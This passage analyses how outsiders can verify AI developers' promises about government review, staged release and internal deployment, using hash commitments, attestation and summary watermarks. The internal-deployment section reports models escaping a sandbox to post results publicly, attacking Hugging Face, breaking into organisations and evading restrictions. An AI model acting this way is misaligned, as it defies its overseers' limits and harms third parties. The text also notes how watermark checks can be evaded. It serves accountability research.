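2. **Send few requests, slowly.** To check one name, a single request and its controls are usually enough. If the provider returns a rate-limit error, stop for as long as it asks. GitHub warns that customers who keep sending requests while limited may lose access. Don't generate lists of possible names, and don't time replies to get around a uniform error that the provider chose deliberately.
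3. **Save the evidence as you collect it.** Keep the full request and reply with the details of the test, but remove the secret key.
4. **Don't try to use a restricted model.** Where a provider offers a lookup that returns a model's details without running it, use that. The control probe for a refusal should be an ordinary model that the account hasn't enabled, never one that the provider restricts for safety. If a restricted model answers anyway, stop after that reply, save it and tell the provider.
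5. **Report a security fault privately before publishing it.** A model named on a public documentation page needs no warning. An open file store does, and so does a login that reaches a model it shouldn't.

Willison's record of the Fable 5 suspension shows that a good observation can require very little probing. His program sent the word "hi" about once a minute to a model on general sale. The last successful reply arrived at 18:57:59 Pacific time and the first failure at 18:59:00, so his account lost access within that 61-second interval. The log also includes the full error message and the request ID.

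A provider that is privately told of a fault may remove the evidence when it fixes the fault. The auditor should therefore save a minimal copy of the evidence before giving notice and, if the finding is likely to be disputed, ask an independent researcher to examine it, as Fortune did. The auditor can publish an urgent finding immediately and keep the method private until the provider has fixed the fault. For example, the auditor could report that customers were using Heron 3 on September 1 but not explain how to reach it.

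## What outside observation shows about review and staged release

An auditor who follows that rule collects dates, replies and saved pages. Judging a promise from this evidence usually depends on three dates: R, when an outside reviewer, such as a government body, first gets the model; P, when the first partner gets it; and G, when it becomes generally available.

Outsiders can usually date G, because any customer can test for it. They can sometimes find a latest possible date for P, when a partner or the developer mentions early use. They normally can't see R, because reviewers use private access that leaves no trace on a public channel.

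### A sighting five days before launch

Suppose Calder releases its next model, Heron 4, to everyone on December 10. On December 5, a customer requests heron-4 from a cloud platform and gets a 403, while an invented name gets a 404. The platform therefore probably had a record of the name five days before G. At least four histories would have produced the same replies:

| History | R | P | Platform registers the name | G |
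|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | November 1 | December 1 | December 4 | December 10 |
| Late review | December 9 | December 1 | December 4 | December 10 |
| Partners but no review | Never | December 1 | December 4 | December 10 |
| Neither | Never | None before launch | December 4 | December 10 |

With a full review, officials get the model 30 days before any partner, the longest period Executive Order 14409 describes. With a late review, they get it eight days after the partners and one day before the public. The customer sees the same 403 error in every case, because registering a model's name doesn't depend on a review.

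Bayes' rule gives the same result in numbers:

odds of a review after the sighting = odds before × P(sighting | review) / P(sighting | no review)

If platforms register 60% of reviewed models at least five days early, and 60% of unreviewed ones, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and an early registration doesn't change the odds that a model was reviewed. Companies that submit models for review may also plan their launches further ahead, which might raise the first rate to 70%. A checker who started at 50% would then move to about 54% after seeing an early registration. Nobody has measured these rates, but it is hard to think of a reason they would differ much.

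Seeing a model's name long before its launch isn't evidence that the provider reviewed the model. For example, the name claude-sonnet-5 appeared on Google Cloud almost five months before the model launched, which left time for several 30-day reviews, whether or not any took place.

Outsiders can occasionally rule out a long review. If Heron 4 can describe an event of November 20 without searching the web, Calder was still training it then, and nobody can have studied that snapshot for 30 days by December 10. The reviewers could still have had an earlier snapshot, so whether this breaks the promise depends on which snapshot the promise covers. The gap between a model's knowledge cutoff and its launch is often too long for this check. For Fable 5.1, it was about two months.

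A company that states when officials first received a model makes that claim partly testable. If Calder announces that officials first got Heron 4 on November 20, and a partner's blog post from November 12 describes using it, then officials didn't get it first. The absence of such a post would be only weak evidence that they did, because partners often sign confidentiality terms. A vague statement, such as "in the weeks before launch", gives outsiders almost nothing to test.

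### One answer against a hundred refusals

Calder said that only forty companies could use Heron 3 in September. As with Mythos 5, one authentic reply from the model to any other customer's account that month would disprove this. A refusal is evidence about only one account at one moment.

Many refusals together do limit how common access can be. Suppose a checker draws 100 accounts at random from all of Calder's customers, and none of them has access. If a share *p* of all accounts had access, the chance of drawing 100 without it would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

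(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295, or about 3%

Statisticians often shorten this to the "rule of three", which says that after *n* refusals and no successes the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*.

If Calder has 100,000 accounts, a bound of 3% still allows for nearly 3,000 of them to have Heron 3, about 75 times as many as Calder promised. To lower the bound to forty accounts, or 0.04%, the checker would need about 7,500 refusals in a row. But a sample of that size would include about three of the approved companies on average, assuming one account each. The checker would then need Calder's list of approved companies to tell whether Calder had kept its promise.

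The calculation also assumes that the test detects access on every account that has it. If a wrong region or an empty quota hides access on one in five of those accounts, the bound rises from 3% to about 3.7%. Access must also stay the same throughout the test. The checker has to sample from the population the promise covers, so a hundred accounts in Germany can't support a claim about customers worldwide.

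Only the provider has a list of accounts to sample from, so a checker would probably have to ask for volunteers. That breaks the assumption of random selection, and the error is likely to favour the provider. Approved customers have signed confidentiality terms and have little reason to join a public test, while people who want the model and can't get it are keen to take part.

Suppose 5% of accounts have access, but their owners are a tenth as likely to volunteer as everyone else. Only about 0.5% of volunteers would then have access, and the chance that a sample of 100 volunteers would include nobody with access is 59%, compared with 0.6% under random selection. The checker would probably report an upper bound of 3% when the true figure was 5%. Recruiting more volunteers of the same kind would make the bound look tighter without correcting the error.

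To stay within the conduct rule for auditors, volunteers should check their account's model list and not try to run the restricted model.

### The Mythos models, April to July 2026

Anthropic opened, restricted, withdrew and restored access to its Mythos-class models within three months. Outsiders could observe some of these changes directly but had to take others on trust.

| Date | Event | What outsiders could observe | What rests on statements |
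|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Private preview of Mythos | The model's name in public documentation, marked invitation-only | Which organisations had access, and since when |
| May 17 | Mythos appears in Google Cloud without a "Preview" label | The entry itself, in screenshots | What Google or Anthropic wanted it for |
| June 9 | Launch of Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for partners | Any customer could use Fable 5 | That both use the same underlying model, and that outside bodies tested it first |
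| June 12 | Withdrawal of both | Requests for Fable 5 began to fail | The government's directive and its reasons |
| June 26 | Partial return of Mythos 5 | Nothing, unless an approved organisation spoke | The approval, and who got access |
| July 1 | Return of Fable 5 | Requests for Fable 5 worked again | The terms on which the government lifted its controls |

Early-access customers already had the model by March 26, so the private preview that Gerstenhaber announced on April 7 doesn't mark P. Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos in Google Cloud* (2026) reports that roughly 50 organisations had access in May, including 12 founding partners. For the reasons above, outsiders couldn't have checked that number by testing accounts.

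The May sighting came from X users, who posted screenshots of an entry called base-model-claude-mythos and said it hadn't been visible the day before. Build Fast with AI interpreted the entry as infrastructure work rather than a sign of an imminent launch, and expected limited business access in the second half of the year and consumer access in 2027 or later. Fable 5 launched 23 days after the sighting. The forecast was partly right, since the version without Fable's safeguards remained restricted, but readers who relied on it to predict when they could use a Mythos-class model were wrong by at least half a year.

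The launch on June 9 is easy to confirm. AWS (2026) announced that Fable 5 was generally available through two channels, and any customer who met the terms could try it. It is much harder to establish whether anyone outside Anthropic had reviewed it first. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that in the weeks before launch it had worked with the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. Anthropic gave no start date and didn't say how many of those hours the government contributed, so the statement is evidence that R came before G but can't show whether R came before P.

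The withdrawal three days later is the best-documented step. Anthropic says the directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. Willison's log shows his account losing Fable 5 a little over four and a half hours after the time Anthropic gave. The log confirms the withdrawal but not the directive, since it would look the same if Anthropic had withdrawn the model for its own reasons.

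The evidence for the directive is still good, because two parties that disagreed about it gave matching accounts and had no obvious motive to invent it together. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, defended it and later explained in a letter seen by Reuters why his department had lifted it.

Outsiders could see almost nothing of the partial return on June 26, and published descriptions of it differ. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions "a set of US organizations". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) counts more than 100 companies and federal agencies. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a small group of cybersecurity firms, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions only government organisations. Ordinary customers would have had no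 access under any of these descriptions. June 26 is the date of the government's approval, and Anthropic could have switched accounts back on at any time between then and its June 30 announcement.

The return of Fable 5 shows why a checker should record clock times. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says that Reuters reported the end of the controls on June 30, citing an unnamed source, and that Anthropic confirmed it within hours. Anthropic promised the model for July 1 on its own channels and "as quickly as possible" on the cloud platforms. But Classmethod got a reply from Fable 5 on Bedrock at 15:50 Japanese time on July 1, when it was still 23:50 on June 30 in San Francisco. The model may therefore have reached Bedrock no later than Anthropic's own interface. A log of requests to both channels that night could have shown which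 came first.

The model also came back with different safeguards under the same name. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, within days, users complained of more refusals on basic biology and coding. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding tasks would go to Opus 4.8 instead. To measure the change, a tester would have needed replies collected before the suspension, which came just over three days after the model went on sale.

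The clearest case of government review in this history took place after G. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That was in late June, when the model had already been on general sale. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. It doesn't say when CAISI tested the old ones, so Anthropic's account doesn't confirm that CAISI had them before June 9.

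In the same post, Anthropic promised the government early access to future models "before broad release". The executive order instead ties the timing of government access to when partners get the model. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise by giving officials a model after its partners already had it. The promise also covers only models that "materially advance" capabilities relevant to national security, and Anthropic decides which models qualify. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1, and *Claude Fable 5.2* announces the release of a further version. An outsider can date both launches, but would need Anthropic or the government to disclose when officials got access.

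### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave more detail about the government's part in its June release. According to *GPT-5.6 Rumors* (Noles, 2026), OpenAI's documentation still listed GPT-5.5 as the newest flagship on June 22. Four days later, the company opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and that the government had asked for the limited start. It added that it didn't want this to become the long-term default. GPT-5.6 became generally available in July.

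P was therefore June 26 at the latest. R is unclear even with OpenAI's explanation, because a company can show officials what a model can do, for example in a slide presentation, without letting them test it. The statement is decent evidence, though from an interested party, that OpenAI kept a promise that requires only consultation, but it doesn't show that OpenAI kept one that requires access.

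Accounts of the government's role in choosing the partners differ too. OpenAI wrote that it had shared their participation with the government, while *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes them as approved by the government. Under OpenAI's account, officials may only have received a list of names, while under the other they could have turned a company down. A company refused access couldn't have told from the refusal whether OpenAI or the government had decided.

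According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, OpenAI publicly credited an internal model called GPT-6 Astra with ten mathematical results in the summer, so outsiders knew the model existed well before its release began on September 3. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said selected organisations would get access first, and ChatGPT subscribers and API customers would follow "over the coming days".

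The limited stage was thus meant to last days, compared with at least several days and possibly weeks for GPT-5.6. Someone checking daily from an ordinary account could have found the date on which either stage ended. But an observer can't infer anything about a review from the length of either stage, and Sam Altman gave no date in his quoted remarks about submitting Astra for one.

In late October, Astra was still invitation-only on Google Cloud, so a checker who tested only that platform would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was restricting the model everywhere.

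### Documents that came late or not at all

Three disputes show how much outsiders can settle by comparing the date of a document with the date of a launch.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, a document describing how a company built and tested a model. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that the card was still missing on April 9. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated April 16, about three weeks after the launch, and nobody disputed these dates.

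In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) report that a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Google was calling Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview" and planned a fuller technical report once the model family was generally available. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, likewise reports that Google published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. The "preview" label is hard to reconcile with how many people could use the model, which Google was also offering widely to American college students.

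The card's late date didn't show whether the safety tests were also late, because the date would have been the same whether Google launched before finishing them or finished them and held back the results. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought either might have happened.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a pledge it had made in Seoul in 2024 to "publicly report" on its models' capabilities and risks (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The words "publicly report" set no deadline, which weakens the charge that Google reported late. The lawmakers seem to have recognized this, because they asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, and to publish the names of outside testers and the exact testing dates. Outsiders could then have compared the testing dates with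 the release date.

Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that UK AISI and others had tested Gemini 2.5, but its quoted statement gave no dates. It had published a longer report in late June. Because the Seoul pledge was voluntary, no authority ruled on the matter. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list could also mislead someone investigating today, because the date it gives for Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 27, 2025, is the date of an update. The card first appeared ten weeks earlier.

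OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a system card. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to AllSides (2025), and said it wouldn't publish a system card. It pointed out that its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had received a safety evaluation, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the newer model had crossed a risk threshold that the older one had stayed below. They could confirm that the system card was missing, but whether OpenAI owed one depended on whether GPT-4.1 counted as a frontier model, and OpenAI maintained that it didn't.

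The third dispute concerns California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the release as the first that the company treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity, although the company lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework.

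OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research once the model's cyber risk is High. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI lacked these safeguards. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI answered that it needed them only when a High-risk model could also work independently for long periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the system card.

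The dates matter because the clarification came out at the same time as the model. A company could avoid most violations of its framework if it were free to reinterpret it on launch day. A checker who saved a copy of the framework in January can at least show what it said when OpenAI decided to release the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

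Even on OpenAI's reading, it remained unknown whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The company said it did not, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, but admitted having no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public decision is known, so the complaint remains a well-documented allegation.

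### Models that never leave the company

Outsiders can see least about internal deployment, because it has no public endpoint they can test and often no document they can date. Most of what they learned about it in 2026 came from accidents and from the companies themselves.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model that staff used for very long tasks. The model repeatedly found ways around its restrictions, so OpenAI paused access, built new monitoring and then restored limited use. By the time the public heard about the pause, the model had been back in use for several weeks. If OpenAI had promised to suspend a dangerous internal model, nobody outside the company would have known before the disclosure whether it had kept that promise.

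The model left one public trace. Staff had told it to post its results from a programming contest only to the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub too. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it and built on it. They had evidence of what the model could do but no way to learn of the pause that followed. OpenAI disclosed the episode at least ten weeks after it happened, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. In the meantime, the company celebrated the same model's mathematical work without mentioning the problem.

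A more serious incident became public because the victim reported it. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had carried out the attack while running without their usual safeguards in a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face could observe the attack, but the public learned from OpenAI which models were responsible. In a letter from several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained that OpenAI had never confirmed that its "secure and isolated" test environment was isolated.

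Developers also may not know what their internal models have done. The Center for AI Safety reports that OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for several days before the company realised. Anthropic then searched for similar cases and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, starting as early as April. Anthropic could honestly have given a wrong answer if someone had asked in June whether its internal tests were contained.

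The law gives outsiders little help. The internal-use summaries that California receives stay private because legislators dropped a plan to publish them after companies objected. A single science adviser in the state's emergency office reviews them, according to Transformer, and the law sets no minimum standard for their content. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said, "There's no way to know from the outside." Mackenzie Arnold noted on X that even the attack on Hugging Face apparently didn't count as an incident OpenAI had to report.

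The gap may be growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) reported, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and that some wanted to keep future ones for internal use only.

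Readers can't check unnamed sources, and employees who are worried about safety may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But more than two dozen is a large number of sources, and public evidence supports some of what they said. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came from an unreleased version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. In their quoted replies, neither company denied that stronger models existed. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

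If the companies do keep their strongest models for internal use, promises that depend on a release will cover less and less of what matters. A model with no P and no G never triggers a review "before release", a staged rollout or a public report at launch, so the company could keep all of those promises while its staff used the model every day.

### What observation can confirm, refute or not reach

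| Promise | Can observation confirm it? | Can observation refute it? | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government gets the model before any partner | No | Only if the developer or the government states R and a partner's use turns out to be earlier | R, and usually the exact date of P |
| The government gets the model before general availability | No | Only if someone states an R later than G | What officials received, and whether they tested it |
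| Only approved customers can use the model | No; refusals from randomly chosen accounts only limit how common access is | Yes, with one authentic reply to an account outside the programme, barring theft | The full list of approved customers |
| The model is generally available from a stated date | Largely, with ordinary accounts on the named channel | Yes, if eligible accounts with working controls still can't use it | Who had access earlier |
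| The provider has withdrawn the model for everyone | No; only for the accounts tested | Yes, with one authentic reply after the stated time | Internal use, and the reason for the withdrawal |
| A safety document appears at or before release | Yes, with saved copies and a dated launch | Yes, if the promise covers the model and defines "release" | Whether the document is accurate |
| The developer applies the safeguards in its framework | Rarely, and only for safeguards that customers can trigger | Sometimes, if the developer's own documents admit a gap | Internal tests and the judgements based on them |
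| The developer contains, monitors or pauses its internal models | No | Only after an accident, a leak or a disclosure | Almost everything else |

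## Evidence that needs the developer's or a reviewer's cooperation

An outsider would have seen the same 403 error under four different histories of Heron 4, a hypothetical next model from Calder. To tell them apart, a checker has to know when a reviewer first got the model, which snapshot the reviewer got, and whether Calder then released that snapshot. Calder and the reviewer know this and could announce it, but an announcement is more useful if neither can change their account afterwards.

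### Fixing the snapshot with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer can therefore commit to a file in public by publishing its hash, without showing the file to anyone.

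In the history with a full review, officials get Heron 4 on November 1, partners on December 1 and the public on December 10.

1. On November 1, Calder lists the model's files with the hash of each, and then hashes the whole list. The result is *m*.
2. Calder picks a secret random value *r* and calculates the commitment *c* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means that one string follows the other.
3. Calder publishes *c*, and gives the reviewer *r* and access to the files.
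4. The reviewer recalculates *c* from the files it is about to test. If the result matches, it signs and dates a statement that it has access to those files.
5. On December 10, the reviewer hashes the files that Calder is loading onto its servers and calculates *c* again with the same *r*.
6. The reviewer publishes a signed result, and Calder publishes *r* and *m* so that anyone can repeat the final calculation.

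Without *r*, two commitments to the same files would be identical, so competitors could see that Calder had sent one snapshot to two reviewers or resubmitted an old model under a new name.

A match in step 5 shows that Calder hadn't changed any number in the files since November 1. If a web archive saved both *c* and the signed statement that day, Calder and the reviewer can't later agree on an earlier date. But outsiders can check only the signature and the arithmetic, so they have to trust the reviewer's word that *m* describes the real files.

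The match doesn't show how good the review was, how long it lasted, or when the partners first had access. Calder could change its safety classifiers or its system prompt without affecting *c*, unless the list in step 1 includes them.

A mismatch isn't always a breach, because developers often give reviewers unfinished versions. OpenAI says in *strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints (versions saved during training) since it launched GPT-4. It also told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). Each version therefore needs its own commitment. If Calder fine-tuned Heron 4 and sent the reviewer new files on November 20, the reviewer would have had the released snapshot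 for 11 days before partners got it, not 30.

Engineers may also split a model's files among machines or store its weights less precisely before serving it, which changes the hashes. The reviewer then has to hash the original files and repeat the conversion.

A hash alone can't show what a server is running. Calder could let the reviewer hash the right files in step 5 and load different ones an hour later. Printing *c* in every reply wouldn't help, because any server can copy a published string.

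### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors have an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key, and the chip hashes the software it loads into this area. A customer who wants proof of which software was loaded sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash. The fresh number prevents a server from reusing an old proof.

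The customer then checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records, and the hash against that of software whose code experts have inspected. If that software loads only model files that match *m*, the customer knows that the server is using the files the reviewer signed for. The customer's encrypted connection also has to end inside the isolated area. Otherwise Calder could run the signed files on one server to produce proofs and send the conversations to another.

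Cai and colleagues measured what this protection costs. They served Llama-3 8B on one Nvidia H100 processor:

| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Total output per second | 1 | 117 tokens | 99 tokens | 15% |
| Total output per second | 64 | 971 tokens | 943 tokens | 3% |

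The 3% figure matters most to a busy provider, which charges by the token. But the April 2025 test used a small model on a single processor. Larger models run on many processors, and the test didn't measure the overhead of protecting the traffic between them.

Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the chip manufacturer. It also assumes that whoever hosts the machine cannot extract the signing key. Cai and colleagues add that providers must choose to offer it, and that someone must publish or verify the correct hashes. Even then, a proof covers only the software inside the isolated area, so a router or safety filter elsewhere could still change what the customer gets.

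As an easier first step, a provider could sign every reply together with the names of the snapshot, filter and prompt versions used. The provider could still lie about the versions, but the customer would have a signed claim that an investigator could compare with internal records.

### A hidden mark in the model's summaries

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes SUMMARK, a system that needs no special hardware on the provider's servers. A trusted auditor works with the authentic models once, before deployment, and afterwards needs only the reasoning summaries that some services show beside their answers.

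For each model, the auditor uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary. The auditor then trains a small add-on that makes the model use those tokens more often when it writes a summary. The add-on is off while the model writes the answer, and answer quality barely changed in the experiments.

To test a summary, the auditor counts the chosen tokens, *C*, and calculates a score:

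Z = (*C* − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the count, which the auditor has measured in authentic summaries of that length. Suppose Heron 3's 200-token summaries contain 110 chosen tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A summary with only 70 chosen tokens has a score of (70 − 110) / 8 = −5, which is far too low to be chance.

The researchers tested four open-weight models, the largest with 7 billion weights. With a 1% false-alarm rate, SUMMARK detected an average of 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics tasks, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming tasks. Its lowest rate for any pair of models was 87.4%. A text classifier without the hidden mark averaged 87%, 52% and 75% respectively.

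Detection was less reliable when the provider tried to evade it. Bilingual rewriting, which replaces many of a summary's words, cut detection on mathematics to 79% on average and 57% for the worst pair. When the researchers trained a substitute to imitate marked summaries, the auditor accepted up to 63% of the forgeries. SUMMARK also missed most switches to an 8-bit version of the smallest model, although it caught over 90% of such switches for the other three models.

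SUMMARK doesn't depend on the developer's endpoint for a reference, because the auditor gets one from the authentic model before launch. But the test works only if the developer cooperates and can't copy the add-on or the key. It also covers only the summary, so Calder could have Heron 3 write the summaries and Heron 2 write the answers.

Zhang and colleagues define a model's identity as its family and size, which is SUMMARK's main weakness for checking release commitments. A version of Heron 3 that Calder fine-tuned after the review would count as the same model. SUMMARK could help show that Calder serves Heron 3 and not a smaller model, but it isn't designed to show that the released snapshot is the reviewed one.

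### Statements from government testers

CAISI and UK AISI could settle many disputes by stating when they first got a model and which snapshot it was. They have published much more than that before. In November 2024 the two bodies, under their earlier names, released a joint report on their pre-launch tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the report covered biological, cyber and software abilities, and found that jailbreaks could get forbidden answers from the model. It also reported that the model completed 36% of apprentice-level cyber tasks.

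The report is good evidence that reviewers had the model before the public did, because it came from the reviewers. For the 2026 reviews, a government tester could disclose the missing date of first access without publishing any results.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Such an evaluator could read the internal records that show when a review began and which files the reviewer received.

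Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. METR doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do need approval to publish.

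The first report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR published it on November 5 and could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and list much of what was missing, so readers know that they can check little of the reasoning.

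On November 16, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will review OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour, and Goodfire will analyse the models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

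Apollo's team will stay for four months, so its work will run into 2027. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated November 13, describes a six-week pilot, which would end in late December at the earliest. So neither group was due to report by early December.

Apollo's terms are unusually relevant to release dates. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Without OpenAI's confirmation, an evaluator who heard from an engineer that a review had started late would need a dated record before reporting it.

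Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve a team's members and choose which staff the team interviews. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but its information about the restrictions comes largely from the companies' and assessors' own announcements.

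None of the assignments described above includes checking whether a particular release was reviewed on time. Evaluators have deliberately moved away from assessing single releases. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies, on a schedule independent of their launches.

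The most dangerous model may never go on sale, which is a strong reason to evaluate unreleased models, but someone still has to check the promises that companies make about releases. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or refute specific safety claims by developers and publish the result. Evaluators could use this format to check a claim such as "The government had the released snapshot before any partner did."

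### Auditors and regulators

OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for its promise of independent assessment under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the accord's four layers of control don't include a public report, so what outsiders learn may depend on the contract between the company and the auditor.

An auditor with legal duties would depend less on the company's goodwill. Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside auditors, but there are no known public audits under it. Such an audit would help check whether a provider kept a release commitment only if it covered access dates and model snapshots.

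The EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has stronger powers. The Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It can also evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. A provider that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission can use these powers only to investigate duties under EU law, which don't include voluntary promises to American officials. Confidentiality rules also limit what it can publish.

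| Route | Could it date a review and identify the snapshot? | Public results by early December 2026 | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI | Yes, for models they test | Some test reports, such as the one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No known rule requires a dated statement |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, if it examined that question | The November report on AI research | Redactions, which METR can challenge publicly |
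| OpenAI's four assessors | Only with access to the relevant records | No embedded assessment known | Terms differ; OpenAI may ask Apollo for redactions |
| Auditors under the White House Accord or SB 315 | Only if the audit covers it | No audit known under SB 315; the accord's hiring deadline is December 31 | The contract or the law decides |
| EU AI Office | Yes, where EU compliance depends on it | No decision known on a release date | Confidentiality rules |

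### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers object most strongly to losing control of their secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published. They feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take information to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

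These fears are reasonable when an evaluator reads training code, and Anthropic adds that some details could help malicious actors. Anthropic described its redactions in METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The fears hardly apply to a hash or the date on which a reviewer got a model, because neither would help anyone build a model.

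Competitors could still learn from a commitment published before launch that a new model was coming. Calder could publish *c* without a model name, and the reviewer could archive a hash of its signed statement and withhold the text until launch.

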